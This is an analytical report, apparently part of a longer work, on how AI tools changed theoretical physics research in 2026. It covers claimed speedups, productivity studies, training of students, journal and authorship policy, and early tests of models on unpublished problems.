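Schwartz and Ginsberg agreed on more than their talks suggested. Both thought that people still chose the research problems in March 2026 and that machines might take over that job within ten years. They disagreed about whether language models could produce an original answer. Mathematical results from that autumn support Schwartz's view, at least where a proof can decide the matter. The two men also gave their audience very different impressions of the next ten years. Ginsberg told the young physicists that he remained "hopeful that we have a role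 to play", but did not promise that the role would last.

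## How much faster research became

Schwartz's C-parameter project took him two weeks with Claude. In his essay for Anthropic, he estimated that it would have taken three to five months working alone without AI, and one to two years with a second-year graduate student. He concluded from these figures that Claude had "accelerated my own research tenfold".

Schwartz estimated that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or about 13 to 22 weeks. Finishing it in two weeks was therefore 6.5 to 11 times faster. "Tenfold" matches this comparison, near the top of the range, while the comparison with one to two years gives a speedup of 26 to 52 times. In his account of the Harvard panel, Pattison puts the solo time at about four months, which makes the speedup just under ninefold.

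Schwartz uses the other comparison at the start of the essay, writing that the paper took two weeks "instead of the usual year". That is 26 times faster, but it compares Claude with a beginner. A student who spends a year on such a project is mostly learning how to do it, and the supervisor ends up with a better-trained physicist as well as a paper.

### One project and an estimated alternative

Schwartz did the calculation only once, with Claude, so the three to five months is his estimate of how long it would have taken without Claude. He was well placed to judge, having co-written two closely related calculations, but experienced people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025 METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned experienced programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later report on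 a survey, METR (2026) added that the programmers had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, so the slowdown is little evidence about Schwartz's project, but the misjudgement is more relevant because his claim depends on the same sort of estimate.

Schwartz's choice of problem also favoured a large speed-up, because he could check the work at every step. The resulting paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), describes the C-parameter as "an ideal testing ground" for a method that he and two colleagues had already developed. On an unfamiliar problem, he might have needed weeks to discover that the jet functions were wrong, or might have missed the error. The project was also very likely to succeed, whereas much of a physicist's time goes into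 attempts that fail.

His rule of giving Claude only text prompts slowed the work, so a physicist who only wanted the result could probably have got it sooner.

Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours supervising Claude, or 25 to 30 hours a week, in December, when professors do little teaching. He doesn't say how many hours a week he would have spent on the calculation without AI. At 10 hours a week, three to five months of work would have taken him about 130 to 220 hours, so Claude would have cut his own labour by a factor of only two to four. At 40 hours a week, it would have taken about 520 to 870 hours, and the factor would be 9 to 17. Comparing calendar time gives the right factor for his labour only if he would have kept up the December pace for months.

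It also isn't clear whether the 50 to 60 hours include the calculations Schwartz did himself. Pattison reports that he did these alongside Claude's to check the model's work, and didn't show them to the model.

Controlled experiments would settle some of these doubts, but they are getting harder to run. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Returning programmers finished 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both results were consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Schwartz's work would now be just as hard to time, since he typically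 moves between four or five open projects, checking output and sending new prompts.

### Faster tasks and faster projects

Even an accurate measurement of one task would not show how much faster research as a whole had become. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 60 of those hours go 20 times faster. The 60 hours shrink to 3 and the other 40 stay the same, so the project takes 43 hours. It has become 2.3 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

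$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much one faster component will speed up a whole machine. The blogger Dubach has applied it to software development, where he estimates that writing code is 25% to 35% of the work. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, development would be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up of the whole if that share goes 20 times faster | Speed-up of the whole if that share takes no time |
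|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 20 |

If AI does tasks 20 times faster, it must speed up about 95% of the work to make research ten times faster overall. No tool can produce a tenfold gain if more than a tenth of the work continues at its old pace.

Schwartz's December project may well have met this condition, because he designed it so that Claude would carry out every step. If he would otherwise have worked on it full time, his 50 to 60 hours of supervision were 6% to 12% of the labour. But he claimed that Claude had accelerated his research, which includes work that this project didn't require. He already had the problem and the method, and he didn't have to abandon several promising ideas or persuade a collaborator to help. By March he was using language models in all his research, but a model can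 contribute to every stage of a project without doing 95% of the work.

Abhijit Chakraborty told APS News in Denver about a coding task that went from four or five hours to 10 or 15 minutes. That is 16 to 30 times faster, a larger speedup than Schwartz claimed for his research. But if Chakraborty does one such task in a 40-hour week, he saves a little over four hours, so the week's work goes only about 1.1 times faster. If tasks like this filled half his week, it would go about 1.9 times faster.

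Checking the code could reduce the speedup further. Chakraborty said there had to be "a human counterpart" to make the tool accountable, but it isn't clear whether his 10 to 15 minutes include going through the code. If he spent another hour on that, the task would be less than four times faster. If such tasks had taken up half of a working week, that week's work would then go about 1.6 times faster.

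### What scientists report

Most other estimates from 2026 are lower than Schwartz's. The figure of "as much as tenfold" from the Harvard panel in April does not independently support his estimate, because Schwartz was on the panel and Pattison's article opens with his project. The other figures in the article concern single jobs. For example, researchers had used AI to scan the fine structure of brains seven times faster and to generate 198,000 lines of code for a question in string theory. If a laboratory spent half its time scanning, the faster scans would speed up its work by a factor of 1.75 overall. The number of lines of code does not show how long a person would have needed to answer the string theory question.

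Two days after Schwartz's essay appeared, the software designer Mark Bernstein (2026), in *AI*, wrote that he had been estimating a threefold gain in his own work. He called the results "astonishing either way". His estimate could differ from Schwartz's because they do different work, even if their tools are equally good. With a tool that is 20 times faster, a threefold gain means that AI speeds up 70% of the work, compared with 95% for Schwartz's tenfold gain.

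The median speed-up was also threefold in METR's survey of 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, conducted between February and April 2026. METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The two measures can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but if the display was never worth a week's work, the gain in value is smaller than the speed-up suggests.

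METR looked closely at the seven survey respondents who had put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more and had too little information about another two. The seventh seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. Schwartz's claim is about speed, so the survey doesn't contradict it. But a reader who takes "ten times faster" to mean ten times as much good physics is making a much stronger claim than he did. The survey is weak evidence about scientists in general, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

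The study most like Schwartz's project comes from climate science. In late 2025, 13 scientists used a Gemini-based system to write an assessment of whether a major system of Atlantic currents is stable. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) report that the scientists were logged in for 46.5 hours in total. They estimated that similar work would normally take 100 to 200 hours, which implies a speed-up of about two to four times. Yet in a survey afterwards, 38% of the scientists put the speed-up at seven times or more, which would mean the work normally takes more than 325 hours.

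The logged hours are approximate, because the system could miss reading the scientists did elsewhere and count some idle time as work. The scientists were also co-authors of the study with staff from Google DeepMind, which built the system. The mismatch still matters for the tenfold claim, because the same group reported much larger speedups when asked for a multiple than when asked for hours. Schwartz's "tenfold" is also at the high end of what his own durations imply.

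Few studies have measured physicists directly, and the best recent one tested quality instead of time. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) compared literature searches for eight real research projects. A specialist searched the literature for each project, and students new to the projects did the same search with three AI tools from mid-2025. Fewer than 6% of the references appeared in both the human and AI lists. The tools found many relevant papers that the specialists had missed, but 3% of the AI references did not exist, and another 64% had at least one error, such as a wrong author, year or link.

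A tool can produce a list like that in minutes, but the physicist then has to look up every entry, which uses up much of the time saved. By 2026 the time lost to checking had fallen sharply. When Hell and colleagues repeated one of the searches with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, they found no invented papers and no incorrect details. One project is a small test, but it suggests that estimates based on 2025 models may now be too low for this part of a physicist's work.

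### Programmers and finished software

The evidence about programmers is much better, because software companies record every change to their code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told its engineers to double their output with AI, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Over the final year, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

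He and his colleagues could firmly attribute only part of this increase to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across the whole company in early 2026, perhaps because of better models or for other reasons, so the true effect of AI is between 1.5 and 2.09 times. The gain was only about 12% when a developer first adopted the tools, so a brief trial would have missed most of the benefit. The people who used the tools most gained the most.

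The extra code roughly doubled each reviewer's load, because the company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, and automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though that figure might not capture slower damage. Schwartz could not have saved time by cutting back on review, because he would have published the wrong jet functions if he had accepted Claude's December draft unchecked.

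Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gains further, from the first lines of code to finished software. They used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%.

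Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates how much of the gain was lost. The 180% figure includes agents that work on their own, and Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases. Without them, commits rose by 140%, so the gap is still very large. It is wider if the goal is software that people use. New apps became more common in three of the four app marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them.

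Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern much as Amdahl's law does. People still have to test, review and release software, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It would be zero if extra code could not replace any human effort, as Amdahl's law assumes. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, which is low enough for the human steps to limit the gain severely.

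Anthropic's reports about its own staff show a similar gap. In July, METR (2026) noted that, according to Anthropic, the Claude Mythos Preview model had led staff to add eight times as many lines of code to the company's programs, while staff estimated that their productivity had risen about fourfold. METR added that Anthropic had urged great caution about the self-reported productivity figure.

Theoretical physics might lose less of the gain between the first draft and the finished product than software does. A theorist working alone doesn't need a release manager or five colleagues to approve a change, and Schwartz could act on Claude's output as soon as he had read it. But programmers can often run automatic tests that catch mistakes in seconds, while Schwartz needed hours to confirm that a single assumption was wrong. Demirer and colleagues caution that their figures may not carry over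 to other fields, because generative AI has advanced furthest in software.

### Faster failure on harder problems

People have asked Schwartz why, if his research is ten times faster, he isn't writing a paper every two weeks. In the Anthropic essay, he answers that he sees no reason to. He says he is learning a great deal every day and trying "some ambitious problems, most of which fail". He expects other scientists to do the same as they catch on, choosing harder problems over more papers.

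This is a sensible use of the time, and paper counts would be a bad test of the claim anyway, since AI makes papers easier to write whether or not they contain anything new. But the answer also removes the most obvious evidence that the speed-up extends beyond one project, because a physicist who fails at ten hard problems in a year publishes no more than one who fails at a single problem.

Failing faster can still be very valuable. Suppose a hard problem takes a year to attempt and has a one in ten chance of working out. A physicist would solve about one per decade. If AI cut each attempt to five weeks, the physicist could make ten attempts a year and solve about one a year. If the physicist then moved to problems with a one in a hundred chance, the rate would drop back to one per decade, and any gain would have to come from that one result being more important. Schwartz's remark that most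 of his problems fail is consistent with either case, and also with no gain at all.

To tell these cases apart, physicists would have to record their failures. Before starting a problem, Schwartz could write down why it mattered, how long he would expect it to take without AI and how likely he thought he was to succeed. He could then log his hours and the outcome, and compare the results with his record from before 2025. Specialists could judge the importance of the results without knowing which had involved AI. The mathematicians' evidence from October 2026 is more useful than Schwartz's in one respect, because Leech and colleagues could compare the number of results with the number of problems attempted, while nobody outside Schwartz's office knows how many problems he attempted.

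Experimenters could measure a gain in quality more directly. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), which analyses collisions recorded by the ATLAS experiment, describes human time as the scarcest resource in large collaborations. It predicts that AI agents will soon make much more elaborate analyses standard, because they can try improvements that nobody has time for. A collaboration could test this by having agents reanalyse data it had already published and seeing how much smaller the uncertainties became. It could then express the gain as how much more data the old analysis would have needed to reach the same precision, as physicists did for machine learning in the search for the Higgs boson.

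## Students, papers and journals after the summit

Physicists soon argued about what Schwartz's essay for Anthropic meant for students, since Claude had done a typical second-year problem under close supervision. Schwartz acknowledged that this "grunt work" is one of the main ways graduate students learn, but he called handing it over "a welcome relief". He also argued that people's remaining advantage is taste, and that taste takes long experience to develop. If students get that experience from routine calculations, handing them to a model may also keep students from developing taste.

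### What a first research problem is for

A week after the essay, Karamanis (2026), a cosmology postdoc at the University of California, Berkeley, published the fullest statement of this worry, *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*. Karamanis imagines a new professor who gives two students, Alice and Bob, each a project that would take the professor a month or two and should take a beginner about a year. Alice reads the papers with a pencil in hand, writes her own code and often gets stuck. Bob has an AI agent summarise the papers, debug the programs and write the text. Each publishes one sound paper, and their weekly meetings with the professor sound the same, so a hiring committee can't tell them apart. But Alice can now tell when something is wrong with a plot, while Bob is still a beginner without his agent.

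Karamanis thinks the project was meant to produce a scientist and the paper was only a means to that. He takes this view from David Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, who argues that a group should give a student a project because it will benefit the student, whether or not anyone needs the result.

Schwartz's estimates suggest that supervisors don't take on students for speed, since he expected the C-parameter calculation to take much longer with a student than alone. Meeting a student for an hour a week over the one to two years he allowed would take him about 50 to 100 hours, compared with the 50 to 60 he spent supervising Claude. For similar effort, a supervisor could get a paper in two weeks with Claude, or a paper and a partly trained physicist in one to two years, so one who only wants the paper has little reason to choose the student.

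Rafael Martínez-Galarza, deputy director of the AstroAI group at the Harvard–Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, told Sokol that he could turn much of what he discusses with students into a prompt and get results much faster. He hadn't wanted to say so in a group discussion the day before, because students were in the room. He wasn't sure he wanted to work that way, and thought spending months solving a problem with a person would be more rewarding than spending minutes with a chatbot.

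Karamanis also interprets Schwartz's experiment differently from Schwartz. In his view "the supervision is the physics", because Schwartz could catch Claude's errors only after decades of doing similar calculations by hand. If Bob had been in charge, he argues, the paper would have been wrong and nobody would have known. The wrong jet functions in the December draft support his argument.

His answer to people who expect better models is weaker. He says stronger models will only widen the range of problems a supervised agent can tackle, and that someone will still need to know what the answer should look like. This assumes that humans will still have to do the checking. When a program can check the result, as with the recursion for the gluon formula, a beginner can have good reason to trust a result he could not have derived.

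In *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, posted two days after Schwartz's essay, Douglas Natelson had already written that university research is also about educating people and that the field still needs to train experts. He added in the comments that Schwartz's argument seemed to have an unstated endpoint, at which models no longer need experts to check them and learning theoretical physics becomes "a specialist hobby". He was not ready to believe this would happen soon.

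Alice and Bob are invented, and Karamanis has no measurements of what students lose. His impression is that junior students now turn to an agent before a textbook. His best evidence is an old observation about teaching, that students who read worked solutions feel they understand them and then fail the exam. Departments could test his claim by having some students use AI agents for their first project and others work without them, then giving both groups an unfamiliar calculation to do unaided. They could also identify a student like Bob fairly easily, since many doctoral programmes already hold oral examinations and a few questions about his own paper would probably be enough.

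Some of the struggle may also teach very little. A commenter under Natelson's post, who had worked in several branches of physics and biology before getting a tenure-track job, said it had taken more than a decade to learn enough to ask useful questions across them. The commenter thought language models could have made this much quicker. Sarah Demers, the Yale physicist who spoke at the APS town hall, told Quanta Magazine that a new undergraduate in her group might once have spent five months getting to a first meaningful plot. She hopes that spending less time struggling with code will leave students more time to consider which questions are worth asking. She also pointed out that some American doctoral programmes used to require students to read German, because important papers were written in it. Departments eventually dropped the requirement, and she is trying to keep an open mind about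 which of today's skills students will no longer need.

Karamanis anticipates this objection and argues that nobody can tell useful drudgery from useless drudgery. A student may realise only years later which debugging taught them something important. That may be true, but the same argument would justify keeping almost any chore.

An introductory physics course at California Polytechnic State University offers one possible compromise. Jennifer Klay and her colleagues had students use smartphone motion sensors to analyse tremors like those caused by Parkinson's disease. According to APS News' *AIP report* (2025), the students learned to pick out the important data by hand, so they understood what a Fourier transform would do for them, before they used a chatbot to help carry it out. Karamanis says that colleagues who use agents well also learned to do the work before they delegated it.

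But a doctoral student has a reason to skip the first stage. Karamanis concedes that Bob is acting rationally, because academic hiring rewards the number of papers and an agent might let him write three instead of one. More than 20 physicists who discussed the subject at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara in December 2025 agreed that students should sometimes work by hand even when a machine could do the job. In the group's report, *Discussion summary*, Thais, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) write that a doctorate exists to educate the student as well as to speed up the supervisor's research. Students who follow this advice will still have to compete for jobs with students who don't.

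### Experiments and music theory

Schwartz advised students to take language models seriously by learning what they do well and badly instead of dismissing them after one invented answer. He recommended buying the $20 subscription. Natelson remarked that Schwartz was hardly unbiased, since his essay was on the website of a company that sells one. A physics graduate student who spoke anonymously to Sokol said the essay implied that everyone in the student's office was "obsolete until they become a third-year grad student". The student doubted that they were so easy to replace, but was already using the tools.

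Schwartz also advised students who want a scientific career to consider experimental work, because thinking can't replace measurement. No amount of computing, for example, will show what is inside a human cell. Much laboratory work also needs a sense of touch. An experimenter may have to reach into a cramped vacuum chamber and tighten a steel flange by feel, or turn a knob to move a laser beam by a fraction of a millimetre. Schwartz thinks a robotic hand that could do such jobs safely would be extremely difficult and expensive to build.

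The cost of robots strengthens his second reason. Robots pay for themselves when they repeat a task many times, as they do in laboratories that make and test one material after another. A physics experiment is often the only one of its kind, and the awkward flange might need tightening twice a year, so even a capable robot might not be worth buying and programming. This protection would weaken if someone built a cheap general-purpose robot that could learn new tasks from instructions.

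But experimenters also make decisions, and AI is starting to take over some of those. Demers works on Mu2e, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago that looks for a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, turning into an electron. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy chose 278 projects for its Genesis mission, including one that will use AI to help control Mu2e. Physicists there have to decide how long and how strongly to run the magnets, where to put the target and which systems to switch on. Demers told Quanta Magazine that tuning such machines can feel "more of an art than a science" and called AI's help "a godsend". People learn this kind of skill over years. A student who moves into experimental physics to get away from AI may end up doing manual work while AI chooses the settings. Schwartz half expects this, writing that AI "will certainly be bossing us around".

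Experiments also cost far more than a subscription. The Santa Barbara group argued that progress in physics depends less on new ideas than on building and running large experiments to test them. If so, an abundance of cheap theory should make measurements more valuable. But it won't fund them, and American funding has been declining. In September 2026, *The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences* (Duncombe 2026) reported that the National Science Foundation had made fewer grants in these fields that year than in most years of its history. The foundation then ended its fiscal year with more than $1 billion uncommitted, according to APS's *Newsroom*. Schwartz's advice directs students toward work that will still need people, but that work will also need funding.

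Schwartz was less encouraging about the longer term. He expects AI to outperform people in every domain in about ten years, and he can imagine theoretical physics then becoming like music theory or French literature, a subject for people who enjoy a certain way of thinking. He found it ironic that the humanities, which science and engineering have been displacing for 30 years, might be all that survives.

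This would still leave some jobs in theoretical physics, but different ones. Universities employ music theorists largely to teach, and few of them have research grants that support a team of students and postdocs. A theoretical physics department run the same way would keep some of its professors but lose many of its junior researchers, because a government that had been paying for results could get them from a machine. Teaching would not be a secure source of jobs either. *Physics departments face widespread closures* (Venzon, 2026) reports that more than 100 American colleges and universities have stopped offering a physics major since 2008, and for most of that period language models could not do any physics.

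Hogg's defence of astrophysics is close to Schwartz's comparison. He also thinks people go into the field more because they want to do it than because they want to know the answers. But he considers this the purpose of the subject now, while Schwartz sees it as what will be left after AI has taken over the rest. Karamanis, who agrees with Hogg, admits that this defence is "a hard sell to a funding agency".

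Cecilia Garraffo, who leads the AstroAI group, disagrees with Hogg. She told Sokol that she loves chasing the truth, and that hiding it so that people can feel they discovered it would be "very narcissistic". Yet she would ideally like AI to stop improving once it can solve hard, well-posed problems, so that people would still choose the questions and interpret the answers. In spring 2026 the models could not yet solve such problems. She had asked Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative theory of gravity, and they "failed miserably". Claude wrote an impressive-looking paper that turned out to restate existing ideas in a complicated way.

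Schwartz's ten-year forecast may be a poor guide for students choosing a career. If AI does outperform people at everything, a student who left physics for engineering or finance would face the same competition there.

### Student numbers and jobs

It is too early to tell from admissions figures whether this argument has put anyone off a physics doctorate. American programmes mostly take applications in December and January for the following autumn, so students who started in autumn 2026 applied before Schwartz published his essay. The first applicants who could have read it are applying now, to start in 2027.

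The number of new science doctoral students was already falling before the summit. MATR's *As Universities Cut Back Research New Ph.D. Enrollment in the Sciences Dropped* (2026), which reposts the summary of a New York Times report, gives a 10% drop in 2025. Most of the decline was among students from abroad, though fewer Americans started as well. The 2025 entrants had mostly applied around the end of 2024, when language models were still poor at research-level physics, so AI is unlikely to explain much of the fall.

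Weaker evidence from the following year supports the same conclusion. LaChance (2026), in *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year Amid Drop in International Applications*, an article on a conservative blog, quotes figures for doctoral programmes that are not limited to physics. Applications from abroad fell by 21%, but those from Americans rose by 3%. If fear of AI were keeping people out of doctoral programmes, American applications should have fallen too. Feder (2026), in *Young scientists in US reconsider their future*, attributes growing doubts about research careers in physics and neighbouring fields to uncertainty over funding and visas.

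Established scientists also worry more about money than about AI. In summer 2026 the American Institute of Physics asked more than 2,000 members of its affiliated societies to choose up to three of the most important issues facing science and engineering. *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that 74% chose federal funding, 61% public trust in science and 49% AI. Most of those who chose AI thought it could do both good and harm. Nearly a fifth of all respondents had lost funding for something they had planned, but 54% would "definitely" encourage a talented young person to enter the field.

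So far AI has also provided jobs for physicists. Almost one in five people who finished a physics doctorate and entered the workforce in 2024 were working in AI development, according to the institute's survey of graduates, which APS News reported in 2025. The Santa Barbara group saw this as an argument for the degree, because physicists learn to model complicated systems of any kind. But AI development may not remain a safe alternative to academic work, since much of it is writing and testing code, which the models now do well.

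### More papers, and perhaps narrower ones

The effects on journals are easier to see. APS's Physical Review journals receive about 40,000 manuscripts a year. In *APS and the Physical Review*, a May 2026 talk to particle physicists, Sayre (2026), an editor of Physical Review D, listed a "massive influx of amateur papers" among the challenges AI has brought. He said it was difficult to judge how far to trust these papers.

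Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the American Astronomical Society's journals, told Sokol that their submissions have also surged since language models became popular, making it harder to find reviewers. The increase from established astronomers has mostly levelled off, but submissions from outside the profession keep rising. The journals have traditionally given everyone personal feedback, but some of the correspondence is now so odd that Vishniac suspects he is writing to AI agents. He fears that the only remedy will be "pretty much arbitrary gatekeeping", which would also shut out the rare outsider with a good paper.

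The supply of referees depends on how well universities train physicists. In the talk, Sayre asked for referees with a research position and a good publication record, and advised junior researchers to write their first reports with a supervisor. A doctoral student who never learned to find an error in a calculation will not be a useful referee ten years later. If many students end up like Bob, journals will have more papers to check, with fewer capable referees.

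The Santa Barbara group discussed a simple rule for reducing the load. People would do all the peer reviewing, AI would check only the logic, and nobody would publish research that AI could do by itself. The participants thought the rule too crude, because many physicists already use AI and research that AI could do alone can still be useful to others. The rule would also be hard to apply for long. Schwartz's paper would have qualified in January 2026, since Claude could not have written it alone, but a similar paper might not qualify once a better model came out.

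A large study suggests that AI could also narrow what scientists work on. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI as a research tool. Against experts' labels, it scored 0.875, where 1 would mean it found every such paper and flagged no others. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

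Hao and colleagues measured the range of subjects by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They found that AI research covered 4.63% less of this space than other research, and that scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. The researchers concluded that AI draws people towards topics with plenty of data, where they tend to converge on the same solutions to known problems and raise few new problems.

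The study offers little evidence about vibe physics. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so most of the AI in these papers was specialised machine learning, which needs large data sets. That need helps explain why its users crowd into the same topics, but it doesn't apply to a theorist doing algebra with Claude. The study would also probably count a theorist as a non-user if the paper's title or abstract didn't mention Claude. Nor can the comparison show that AI caused the differences in careers, because ambitious scientists with good funding may take up new tools sooner.

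Language models could still narrow physics in another way, by steering everyone towards the consensus answers that Ginsberg complained about. Schwartz expects the opposite, with scientists using the time they save to attempt harder problems. To find out which happens, researchers would have to study papers from 2026 onwards and rely on authors to say whether they had used language models.

### Authors, credit and disclosure

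Schwartz wanted to make Claude a co-author. He posted the paper on arXiv, where physicists share their work before journals publish it, but the site forbids AI authors on the grounds that a language model can't take responsibility for a paper. Schwartz called this "a good point". He described Claude's work in the acknowledgements instead, and wrote there that he was "fully responsible for the scientific content and integrity of this paper".

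Leading journals follow the same principle. Magdalena Skipper, editor-in-chief of Nature, told The Nation's Health that editors agree an AI tool can't be an author, because authorship brings "accountability, as well as credit". *Physical Review Letters*, the best-known APS journal, also bars AI authors, according to *Physical Review Letters AI Policy*, a guide from Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks.

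Schwartz noted that universities don't apply this standard strictly to people. Graduate students often put their names to papers they don't fully understand, and everyone knows that the supervisor is to blame for any errors. But years later a student can still answer questions about the work, correct it and lose reputation over it. Nobody can hold a model to account in that way, and its maker may have withdrawn it by then.

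Banning AI authors makes it clear who is to blame for errors, but it lets the people who write a paper decide how to credit AI. The gluon paper lists five human authors, one of whom signed on behalf of OpenAI, and credits GPT-5.2 Pro with first conjecturing the main formula. Schwartz's acknowledgement is longer and more specific. Hsu's article did not credit AI with its central idea. All three papers followed the convention on authorship, but Hsu's would still have given readers the wrong impression of AI's role.

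APS journals have since tried to fix this with detailed disclosure. Until June 2026 they let authors and referees use AI only to polish, condense or lightly edit text, so a paper like Schwartz's, with all the calculations done by a model, would have broken the rules. The society announced a new policy on 17 June, according to Academic Jobs' *APS Updates AI Policy for Authors and Peer Reviewers*. As Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals* explains, authors and referees may now also use AI to review literature, analyse data, make figures, translate and help with scientific reasoning. In return they must disclose:

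- the name and version of the tool
- what it did
- what instructions they gave it
- how they verified its output

The requirement to list instructions suits a short exchange with a chatbot better than a project as long as Schwartz's. The last item is more useful because Hsu would have had to explain that he relied heavily on agreement between models, and a referee could then have asked for an independent check. Schwartz could have listed his own line-by-line review and the comparison with simulated collisions.

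Referees also may not put material from peer review into unrestricted AI tools, because an unpublished manuscript is confidential. A referee who wants a model to go through 70 pages of algebra therefore needs a tool that keeps the manuscript private.

These rules work only if authors are honest, because editors can't reliably tell how someone did a calculation. Sokol describes a 20-year-old in Chennai, India, who wrote in April that a system he had built had conceived, carried out and written up a study of a distant radio source. By his account, one of the American Astronomical Society's journals accepted the paper in March after review, then rejected it because he had not disclosed how he used AI.

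### Demers and the society's statement

Demers, who leads the effort to write an APS policy statement on AI, has never typed anything into ChatGPT or Claude. She told Quanta Magazine in September that this put her in "a very weird space". She reads a lot about the tools instead, because she feels obliged to understand them well enough to advise students and speak for the field.

She mainly objects that companies have trained language models on other people's writing, probably including her own, without proper credit. She considers this a scientific problem as well as a moral one. Physicists track where ideas come from partly to judge them, and she fears that without attribution they will lose track of "what's valid and what isn't". She gave the example of a book on physics and dance that she wrote with Emily Coates, a former New York City Ballet dancer. Readers who get its ideas from a chatbot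 will not write to her or Coates, who then miss conversations they might have learned from.

She also refuses to let a model write her emails. Difficult emails usually require her to work out how to handle a delicate situation, and a machine-written reply would skip that step. Karamanis makes the same argument about calculations. For the same reason, Demers thinks it "sounds dangerous" for junior researchers to use a language model as a partner in thinking, though she accepts that experienced colleagues find it productive.

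She still uses AI where she sees a clear benefit and can check the result. Besides the work on Mu2e, she welcomes coding assistants that put data from the ATLAS experiment into the right format. She is especially keen on using AI to reopen old experiments whose data can't be read because the necessary computers and programs no longer exist. Her position is consistent if one accepts her distinction between helping with a task and substituting for thinking, but for many tasks in theoretical physics, AI would be doing both.

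In her interview she said that anyone who signs a paper is responsible for its contents and must have some way to validate what a model produced. Physicists agree most on this point, but they disagree about whether the author must also understand how the model works. At the town hall in March she had stressed that AI leaves the methods of physics unchanged. By September she was saying that language models were "massively speeding up calculations" in theory and changing the skills physicists need. The statements are compatible, since standards of evidence can stay the same while training changes a great deal.

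The society's statement is due around spring 2027. APS's *Board and Council Joint Oversight Policies and Procedures* (2026) explains why it takes so long. Only the Panel on Public Affairs, which Demers chairs, may draft the text. The society's Council comments on the draft and its Board votes on it, after which all members have at least 30 days to respond. The panel can then revise the draft before the Board and Council vote on it. They can accept it or send it back but can't edit the wording, and a second refusal normally ends the process. APS warns that the process can take up to a year and that not every proposal succeeds. The Board can issue a statement faster when time is short, but such a statement expires after a year.

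APS must review a full statement within five years of publishing it. One published in spring 2027 could therefore go unreviewed until 2032, a year after Schwartz's five-year forecast ends. A list of approved AI uses would be out of date long before then. A rule that physicists are responsible for the work they sign is more likely to last, provided they can still check that work.

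## Models solve unpublished research problems, summer to November 2026

In May 2026 Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading language model a problem he had solved but never published, so the model could not have memorised the answer. According to Kagan-Kans, the model got it wrong but did better than Raju expected. Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind then asked other physicists for unpublished results so that they could repeat the experiment on a larger scale.

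*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), published in October, tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems. The best agent solved 49.

### What the problems are like

Raju and Netrapalli wanted problems from current research with answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. This was a lot to ask, because physicists who contributed a good result had to delay publishing it. Some contributors used a calculation from their notes that they had never written up. More often, contributors changed something in one of their recent papers so that the published answer no longer helped.

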